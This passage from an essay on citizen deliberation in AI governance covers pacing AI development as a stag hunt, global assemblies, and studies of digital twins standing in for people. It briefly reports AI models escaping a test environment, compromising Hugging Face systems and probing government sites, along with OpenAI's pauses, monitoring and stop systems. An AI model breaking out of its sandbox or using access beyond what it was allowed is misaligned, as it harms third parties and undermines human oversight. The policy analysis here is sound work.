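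Most applications would also not need a jury. *The Last Vote* (2025) suggests matching participation to risk, with public comments for low-risk uses, citizen panels for medium-risk ones, and stakeholders who can veto a decision for high-risk ones. If one application in a hundred needed a jury, the hundred fields would hold 1,000 juries, at a total cost of €67 million.

The burden would still fall unevenly. Organisers in health, education, housing, banking and employment would all want to hear from disabled people, and would probably invite the same few organisations. Suresh and colleagues warn that participation takes time and energy from people who may already be at a disadvantage and may not want to give them. Paying participants would help, but a charity with two employees would not have enough staff to sit on a hundred panels.

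## Slowing deployment until the public has decided

People choose the pace of AI development. If deliberation takes longer than companies now allow, they could release models more slowly, or governments could require them to. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation is partly meant to slow things down a little, so that people have time to reach legitimate and safe decisions.

Many Americans seem to want a slowdown. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. But Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies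 in AI Governance*, notes that polls only broadly indicate what the public would think of particular proposals. A government can't learn from these results which models to hold back, for how long, or what should end the pause.

### The race as a stag hunt

Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, and Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, think a global citizens' assembly could help set the pace. They have promoted choosing citizens at random to govern AI since at least 2023, when they wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Andrew Sorota. Their newer essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), tries to explain why companies keep racing even though their own leaders say they should slow down.

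On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, replied "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang think the race goes on regardless because American companies are racing one another inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials who oppose binding rules say China would win if America slowed down, so the international race serves as an excuse for the domestic one.

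Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma it is often compared to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only after losing faith that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

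The difference between the games comes down to one number. In this invented example, a company has one rival, and higher numbers are better for the company:

| Company's choice | Stag hunt, rival slows | Stag hunt, rival races | Prisoner's dilemma, rival slows | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing whether or not its rival slows down. In the stag hunt, it does better by matching its rival, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the company should slow down when *p* is above two-thirds.

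Additional rivals make this much harder, because the company has to be confident that all of them will slow down. If it has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and the company should race. Every company could want a shared slowdown, think each of the others will probably cooperate, and still race. If better information raised the 90% to 95%, the chance that all five slow down would rise to 77%, and the company should slow down too. A little assurance can therefore change the outcome of a stag hunt without anyone forcing the players to cooperate.

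The argument fails if leaders value a lead more than a shared slowdown. Hendrix reports that President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that China had slowed down would make racing look more attractive. Landemore and Tang answer that a lead is worth less than it seems because an unsafe race might ruin everyone, including whoever is ahead. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, which game theory cannot settle.

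The companies' behaviour doesn't show whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma either. In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have doubted that its rivals would slow down, or it may have judged the risk differently. Altman later discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That fits a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want a joint pause, as long as it could cheat.

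### An independent assembly as a witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires someone to verify that each player is keeping to the agreed pace, and all the players to believe whoever reports the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have started on verification by promising outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds for them to apply. Landemore and Tang think these evaluators' reports could not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore want an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

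Members of such an assembly could not inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on evaluators for technical evidence. They could add their own judgement of what that evidence means, and they would have no stake in which company leads. They might also help companies that already want to slow down. One company may want to wait six months between models and another to limit computing power, and each may suspect the other of choosing the rule that suits it. An outside recommendation would give them a single rule to follow.

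Organisers would struggle to get both the American and Chinese governments to trust the assembly. If they filled 100 seats in proportion to population, about 17 members would come from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers and doubt that members from authoritarian countries could speak freely. Chinese officials might distrust an assembly organised by Western foundations and universities.

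### How organisers might convene it

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give citizens a regular place in international AI governance. Connected by Data, an organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data, runs its interim secretariat. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign wants communities to hold their own assemblies on AI that feed into deliberation among citizens worldwide. In its white paper, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign warns that AI governance without such participation will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

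The campaign is at an early stage. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A place in the UN dialogue would let citizens express their views but would not give them the power to delay a model's release.

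Organisers can build on existing efforts. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several ways to involve citizens around the world. Partners in different countries could run local discussions on a common plan and combine the findings in a global report. Alternatively, an expert body could pay existing assemblies to take on questions about AI, so that a standing assembly on climate, for instance, might consider AI's environmental effects. This would avoid much of the work of recruiting a new assembly. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) reports that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would deal with climate first.

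### What OpenAI's pauses show

Two pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop work on its most capable models. The first came after OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. The new security standards brought "great cost and delays", and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

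OpenAI paused for a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

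OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Engineers designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if the system itself fails.

OpenAI chose when to stop, set the conditions for resuming and judged that it had met them. Public deliberation did not decide the pauses or the design of the stopping system. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An independent body might have insisted on seeing that report before training resumed. Austin objects more generally that a handful of executives and officials make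 such choices without political accountability.

OpenAI's security pauses were also easier than the one Landemore and Tang have in mind, which would have to last until people reached a decision, not just until engineers fixed a fault. OpenAI paused research and training, so people could keep using the models it had already released. The pauses do show that the obstacles to a longer one are mostly commercial and political, since the company evidently has the technical means to stop.

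OpenAI now supports a broader slowdown in principle. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and through government measures that change their incentives and help with monitoring. It promises detailed proposals later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would give each project a regular stopping point, where a government could also require a report from a citizens' panel on certain new abilities, such as acting without a person's approval.

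### How quickly AI's effects arrive

A pause may be less necessary than the pace of AI releases makes it seem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of social transformation will depend less on progress in capabilities than on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument earlier in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small.

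If they are right, comparing the length of an assembly with the gap between model releases exaggerates the problem. A hospital that takes three years to change how it treats patients leaves time for several citizens' juries, however many models come out meanwhile. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time" to shape a technology's effects. But they criticise relying mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe, and they don't want preserving the status quo to become a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

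Their argument applies better to effects that depend on institutions adopting AI than to those that don't. Hospitals, schools and courts have to reorganise before AI changes much of what they do, and they can take their time. But the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in testing at another company, so neither slower adoption nor a delayed release would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL. A pause meant to prevent such harm has to apply to training and testing as well as deployment.

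### Whether governments would wait

Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Condon quotes him as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" because it is far ahead of China. A government that thinks it is winning has less reason to stop than one that thinks the race is close, and a government that is behind may suspect that a pause would make its rival's lead permanent.

Supporters of a slowdown can point to the same week's meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, where they agreed to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Players in a stag hunt need information about each other, so this could be a first step towards assurance. But it falls well short of verification, because sharing information about dangers doesn't show either government what the other's developers are training. The promises of access that Landemore and Tang cite come from two American companies.

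Patel and Wilson hope that a global assembly would involve and educate millions of people, and so weaken the nationalist arms race. The polls suggest that a campaign for a slowdown would find many supporters in the United States. But public pressure affects elected governments more than others. If it slowed only the democracies, their leaders would be even less confident that other governments would slow down too.

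### Finding time and a mandate

Landemore accepts that a proper global process would take years. In her Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she describes the ideal as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global citizens' assembly and preferably combined with local referendums. "But we may not have that much time," she adds. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. An average citizens' assembly takes 47 weeks, about 30 times as long, and few companies would volunteer to wait that long.

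One reply is to hold the assembly before anyone needs its answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance within which officials may act quickly in an emergency, and that assemblies could later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Members might decide, for example, that a company must halt any model that escapes its test environment, and may restart it only with the approval of evaluators it does not pay. Even if the rule took a year to write, OpenAI's staff could apply it in 35 seconds. But the assembly would have to foresee the type of emergency, and the rule could go out of date, as any written principle can.

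Standing panels could handle some of what the rules don't cover. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that randomly chosen panels can reconvene very quickly and divide questions among parallel juries. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together about 2,000 people from across the EU. These panels show that people from many countries can deliberate together, but they are weaker evidence for a global assembly. EU institutions organised them and could act on their advice, while no institution with authority over both American and Chinese developers is ready to act on the advice of a global assembly.

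Landemore and Tang think the way out of a stag hunt is assurance rather than coercion, so the assembly would not need the power to punish anyone, but companies would still have to treat its findings as a reason to act. Snohomish County's assembly gave advice that the council was free to ignore, and a company is unlikely to trust its rivals more because of a report that they can ignore too. Companies could address this by publicly promising, before the assembly meets, to hold back a model until the assembly reports. They would also need to agree on a deadline. Otherwise, members who opposed AI could get their way by prolonging the discussion, though if the deadline were very short, a company could simply wait for it to pass.

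### Systems already in use

A pause on new models does not reduce the number of decisions that existing ones make. At the rate OpenAI disclosed for July 2025, people would have sent ChatGPT about 28 billion messages during the 11 days of its second pause. Developers also have little control over copies of a model that other people already hold, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

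Supporters can reply that slower development makes each public decision last longer. Suppose new abilities make a rule out of date every 26 weeks, and a citizens' jury takes 17 weeks to replace it. An up-to-date rule is then in force for only 9 weeks out of every 26, or about a third of the time. If development slows to half the speed, rules go out of date every 52 weeks. The jury still takes 17 weeks, so each new rule stays up to date for 35 weeks, or about two-thirds of the time. Halving the speed therefore nearly quadruples the time each rule is up to date, and organisers need only half as many juries. Developers would still need some way to apply the jury's rule to billions of messages, whether through written principles, AI representatives or estimates of what people would accept.

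## Whether AI stand-ins are faithful and their decisions accepted

An AI representative that votes on a tenant's behalf has to vote as the tenant would, and an assistant that opens Chloe's archive because it estimates that she would agree has to be right about that. AI representatives and estimates of agreement both depend on fidelity, meaning that a stand-in's statements and choices closely match those of the person it stands for. They also depend on people accepting decisions made without a meeting.

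Written principles and AI mediation depend less on whether an AI represents people faithfully, because people state their own views. People must still accept the resulting decisions, since a model interprets the principles or drafts the group's conclusion. Slower deployment and deliberation within a hospital or newsroom depend less on either faithful representation or acceptance, because people stay in the discussion.

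In researchers' tests, AI has been best at predicting a group's opinions, worse at predicting one person's answers, and worst at predicting how people's views change during discussion.

### Predicting what a group thinks

In an early study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, each between two policies from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had the models predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and politics. The best model was right 77% of the time and several others about 70%, while random guessing would score 50%.

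The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both policies came from the same candidate, so that the rule could not predict a choice, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

These models had no data on the choices of the people whose answers they predicted, so the study is better evidence about groups than about individuals. The models helped most when there was little real data. The choices of about 13 volunteers accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267, and adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. When the researchers started with a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

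Newer systems can predict group opinions fairly well when trained on survey data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports one that predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the system's predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones. But assuming that every group answers like the whole country would have given an error of only 5.6%. Groups often differ little from the national average, so a system can look accurate without having learned much about any of them.

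Models do much worse when given only a description of a person. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six recent models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and asked eight policy questions from national surveys. The models missed the real level of support by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. The study's main model, a version of GPT-6, matched the direction of demographic differences in only 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

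The simulated Koreans were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on the publicly written constitution, is piloting a standard test of how well AI models predict a group's views. In the test, described in CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a group's real answers to some questions and predicts the distribution of the group's answers to another. For example, it might receive young urban American women's views on emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, then predict their views on bonds with chatbots. The test also checks whether predictions improve with more context and are equally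 accurate for different populations.

CIP has not yet published results. It presents the test partly as a way to learn whether people can trust agents to negotiate for them, but a test of group predictions can't establish that.

### Predicting what one person thinks

Suppose 60% of residents support licence-plate cameras and 40% oppose them. Each resident has a digital twin, a model that uses data about a person to predict what they would say or choose. If 60% of the twins support the cameras, they match overall public opinion. But if opponents' twins are as likely to support the cameras as supporters' twins, only 52% of twins agree with the resident they represent. These twins might be good enough for an official estimating public opinion, but residents should not accept them as proxies for their own votes.

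The most encouraging results for individuals come from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by how accurately the person it modeled repeated their own answers two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents given only interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, and those given interviews and survey answers scored 0.86. Agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

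A larger public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. In the first tests, AI twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate on 17 tasks, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own earlier answers when they answered the same questions again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then checked how much of that accuracy came from knowing the person. They invited the same Americans to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins answered the same questions. A twin that chose 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when its person chose 5 was one-sixth of the scale away, so its accuracy was 83%. The researchers also measured the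 correlation between people and twins, which is 1 if the twins perfectly predict who will give higher or lower answers than others, and 0 if they don't predict it at all:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

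Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person improved its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over telling it nothing about them, and by almost nothing over telling it their demographics. The answers did help predict who would answer higher than others, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23.

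These results look worse than Park's partly because the researchers measured different things. Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that each person likes the statements nearly everyone likes. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question. This comes closer to measuring a representative's job, which is to express how its person differs from others. Peng's team also points out that Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

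Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found an even sharper divide between averages and individuals in the original Twin-2K-500 data. They examined 12 experiments in which each person saw one of two versions of a problem. In one experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect of changing the wording fairly well, but among people who saw the same version, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was only 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. The twins predicted individuals' answers so poorly that they could not make up for losing even a tenth of a study's human participants.

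Better models seem to improve predictions of averages more than predictions of individuals. In another test, on how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4. This cut the error in average effects by about half, but the correlation for individuals rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. An agent that has interviewed someone about the exact question being discussed should also do better than a twin that must infer their view from a personality test.

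### Errors that lean the same way

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' mistakes had a pattern, so they would not cancel out in a large panel as random mistakes largely would. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. On average across outcomes, the twins' mean answer was about as accurate as the mean answer of ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins would not fix this, so a company with a million of them might learn less about the public's average view than it would by phoning fifty people.

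The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than those of the people they represented. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive on privacy. If the same is true of questions about AI, a panel of twins would approve weaker rules than a human panel would, which would favour the companies that make the models.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Gudiño and colleagues had already found that all six of their models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated Brazilians better than those of other participants. A process that gave everyone one agent would therefore make their votes nominally equal but represent educated people more accurately.

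### Predicting how people change their minds

An AI stand-in that joins a discussion must also respond to arguments as the person it represents would. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had AI agents play Republicans and Democrats in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. A third agent, told only that it was an American, showed the model's own leaning.

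The partisan agents drifted towards the third agent's view even when it was absent from the debate. Pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people usually become more extreme when they talk to one another. The researchers then retrained a model, in less than ten minutes, on 2,000 politically slanted answers it had written itself. Agents running on the retrained model moved towards its new slant, although their life stories had not changed. A company that supplies the agents' model could therefore influence the outcome of a deliberation about its own products, perhaps without meaning to.

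Taubenfeld's team used older models, but Jang and colleagues found a related problem in much newer ones. They put six agents in each discussion, three on each side, for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and their exchanges looked reasonable and respectful. The researchers then repeated the discussions without letting the agents see one another's messages. With five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as in the original discussions, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on what the other agents said.

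They also compared agents with a real public. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers gave 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents, then took them through short versions of the same stages. The table shows support for finishing the reactors among those who chose a side:

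| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 28.7%–89.0% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34.0%–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6%–49.1% |

With all six models, most of the agents ended up in favor of stopping construction, the opposite of what the real panel recommended. A prediction that the discussion would change nothing would have been off by 0.1 percentage points.

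The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. The researchers gave each agent five facts about its respondent, supplied summaries where the panel had heard experts, and turned off the models' extended reasoning. Agents with more information about their respondents might hold their positions more realistically. When the researchers gave agents their respondents' real first answers, the final result came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents stuck to the side they were given, and an agent that never changes its position predicts its respondent's conclusion no better than the first answer does.

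Whether agents changed sides also depended on who they were told had made the argument. They were less likely to change sides when it came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented the same argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81% to 93% changed sides. This is a concern for citizens' assemblies, whose purpose is for participants to hear from one another.

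An interview with a chatbot may not replace such a discussion either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared deliberative polls with conversations between people and a language model on the same topics. People's opinions moved by about one point on a 0–10 scale. But their views spread slightly further apart after they talked to the model, while the original polls had brought participants closer together and narrowed the gap between political parties. An agent that learns a person's views from such a conversation may therefore start from different views than the person would have reached with other people.

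### Conditions for using simulations

Simulations could still be useful for finding arguments that people would want to consider, which is the use Jang and colleagues think more promising. The risk is greater when officials treat the result as public opinion. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for that:

- **Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.** The historical data that would normally serve as a check may itself be a product of discrimination, so developers should also check the simulation against what members of those groups report. Once a figure enters the official record, later simulations may use it as a baseline.
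- **Developers should not simulate people without their participation.** Those people should help choose the scenarios and outcomes from the start, and be able to challenge the interpretation. Commenting on a finished simulation isn't enough.
- **Nobody should use a simulation without accountability.** A named person or body should answer for each important choice, someone independent of whoever commissioned the simulation should validate it, and people it harms should have a way to seek redress.

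Luo and colleagues worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. They also fear that a simulation turns a political question, such as who should bear a cost, into a technical one that only its developers can dispute.

These conditions would take time to meet, and speed is the main reason to simulate people. But people could help design and check a simulation once and then use it for many questions, as with written principles. They would have to check it again whenever the developer changed the underlying model, since a new model may have new biases.

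### How to test fidelity

Existing studies either compare individuals without a discussion or simulate a discussion without detailed knowledge of individuals. A better test would combine detailed knowledge of individuals with a discussion of a real, pending decision.

A county deciding how long police may keep licence-plate data could recruit 600 residents and have an agent interview each of them. Organisers would divide the residents at random into 60 panels of ten. Before each panel met, its members' agents would discuss the same question using the same evidence, and the organisers would seal the result. After the panel met, they would compare each member's final view and reasons with those of the member's agent.

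The comparison needs several baselines. Organisers should check whether agents predict people's final views better than their own opening answers do, because most people may not change their minds. Testing agents that know only demographic facts would show what the interview adds, and testing agents that can't see one another's messages would show whether discussion has any effect. Organisers should also compare the human panels with one another. If two panels of randomly chosen residents reach the same recommendation only 80% of the time, agents can't fairly be expected to match a particular panel 95% of the time.

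Participants who changed their minds would be the most informative test of AI stand-ins, because a questionnaire could capture the views of those who didn't just as well and at lower cost. If the agents could predict who would change their minds, in which direction and after hearing what, there would be a good case for letting them deliberate on smaller questions.

### The AI penalty

Even faithful agents would be of little use if people rejected their decisions. Most of the evidence on acceptance concerns AI that helps human participants. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,850 German adults. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to people,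 then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

Respondents were less interested when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average was 3.95. They also rated the expected quality 0.29 points lower, from an average of 4.16. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It is fairly small, at about 15% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary) for interest and 22% for quality. The survey asked about a hypothetical event, and people may behave differently when they receive a real invitation.

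The average penalty matters less than who is put off. People who saw large benefits in AI, or few risks, showed little or no penalty, while people worried about AI showed a larger one. This would be a minor problem in a deliberation about parks, but it could bias the result of one about AI, because the people most likely to stay away would be those who most wanted strict rules. The Snohomish County assembly attracted an opponent of AI who might not have sent an agent in her place.

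People were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions or organised arguments, the tasks researchers most want to give it. They objected less to AI that checked facts, although it can make mistakes there too.

None of the tasks involved AI taking a participant's place, which may provoke a stronger reaction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, who asked Germans about decisions in public administration. Respondents considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. Far more people use AI now, so attitudes may have changed.

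One small experiment suggests that people also accept losing more readily when they can see who is on the other side and why. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a display shows these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. The experiment was randomised, and all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and said they understood others better.

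### Satisfaction and legitimacy

All these experiments measure attitudes, and a favourable attitude doesn't make a decision legitimate. Legitimacy depends on people having good reason to accept the decision, and they can like the result or enjoy the process without having one. For example, a resident might be delighted with an agent that won more money for their priorities by writing longer messages than the other agents, but this would give the other residents no reason to accept the budget.

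Asking people whether a process seemed legitimate is a better test, but they can be mistaken about that too. Participants tended to see the Habermas Machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, fears that people who believe this will examine the statements less critically. Their preference for the machine's wording would then come partly from misplaced trust. Sætra also objects that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator whose workings people can't follow may undermine the legitimacy of its results.

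Revel and Pénigaud think there is a more fundamental problem than opaque software. In their view, there is no pre-existing collective will that a sufficiently accurate instrument could measure. Polls, elections and AI summaries each produce a reasonable picture of what people want, but the picture depends partly on the method. If they are right, even perfect twins could not settle what the public wants, because somebody would still have to choose the question, the evidence and how to combine the answers, and the public could reasonably dispute those choices.

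### Deferring to a discussion one did not join

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that deliberation among people, even when well run, gives everyone else a reason to obey. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she examines the claim that the public should accept a citizens' assembly's conclusions because its members are ordinary people who have had time to think.

Supporters of assemblies say that the members mirror the public because organisers choose them by lot, and that deliberation filters the members' opinions and leaves them better informed. Lafont replies that the second claim undermines the first. By the end, the members have heard evidence and arguments that the rest of the public has not, and their opinions no longer match the public's. A resident who still disagrees has to accept the judgement of strangers without having taken part in the deliberation that changed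 their minds. Lafont calls this blind deference and considers it incompatible with self-government, in which citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under for reasons they understand.

Hillary Moralez softened her opposition to AI at the Snohomish County assembly, but that alone gives a neighbour who shared her original view no reason to do the same. Lafont would still hold assemblies, but mainly so that members can bring new arguments to the wider public, challenge majority opinion and warn of problems others have missed.

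Defenders of assemblies have several replies. Landemore, whose *Open Democracy* (2020) makes the case for assemblies with real power, points out that people already live under laws made by elected representatives whose debates they didn't join, so an objection to all deference would also rule out parliaments. People also need not defer blindly if the assembly meets in public, takes submissions from outsiders and explains its conclusions. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that citizens can reasonably use an assembly as a trusted source of advice, since its members are people like them with no election to win. And an assembly doesn't have to make the final decision. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, but the law changed only after voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

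With an AI representative, a resident would no longer have to defer to strangers, because their own agent would have heard the evidence and argued for them. If the agent reliably reached the conclusions its person would have reached, that would answer part of Lafont's objection. But the resident still wouldn't know the reasons, and a predicted conclusion has the same weakness as hypothetical consent. The problem is worse if, as the studies of simulated debate suggest can happen, the agent changed its position for reasons that have more to do with the model than with the resident or anyone else's arguments.

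The defences of assemblies also apply less well to agents. An assembly member can explain at a public meeting why she changed her mind and answer her neighbours' questions, and she has to live under the rules she recommended. An agent can produce an explanation, but nothing guarantees that it gives the agent's real reasons, and the agent bears none of the consequences. Publishing the discussion would help in principle, though few people would read thousands of transcripts. A referendum would restore people's control, but holding one for every question would be too slow to keep pace with AI deployment.

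Perhaps agents' decisions should therefore bind people only provisionally. Residents could have a period to read the main reasons and demand a human panel, and the rule would take effect if too few demanded one. That would suit minor, reversible questions about how a chatbot behaves. But if few residents objected, that would be weak evidence that they agreed, since Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents.

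### How to test acceptance

Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues preferred to speak for themselves, but they had no stake in the result, and the researchers didn't ask anyone who had been left out. To test acceptance, researchers need decisions that people will have to live with, and enough of these decisions to compare.

Schools would be a good place to run a trial, because many are writing rules on pupils' use of AI. Suppose 90 schools agreed in advance to adopt whatever rule their process produced. In 30 of them, chosen at random, a panel of parents, pupils and teachers would deliberate in person. In another 30, AI agents would interview the same mix of people and deliberate for them. In the last 30, the head teacher would decide alone. This last group matters because most decisions about AI will never get a human panel, so agents may only need to do better than an official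 or a company acting without consultation.

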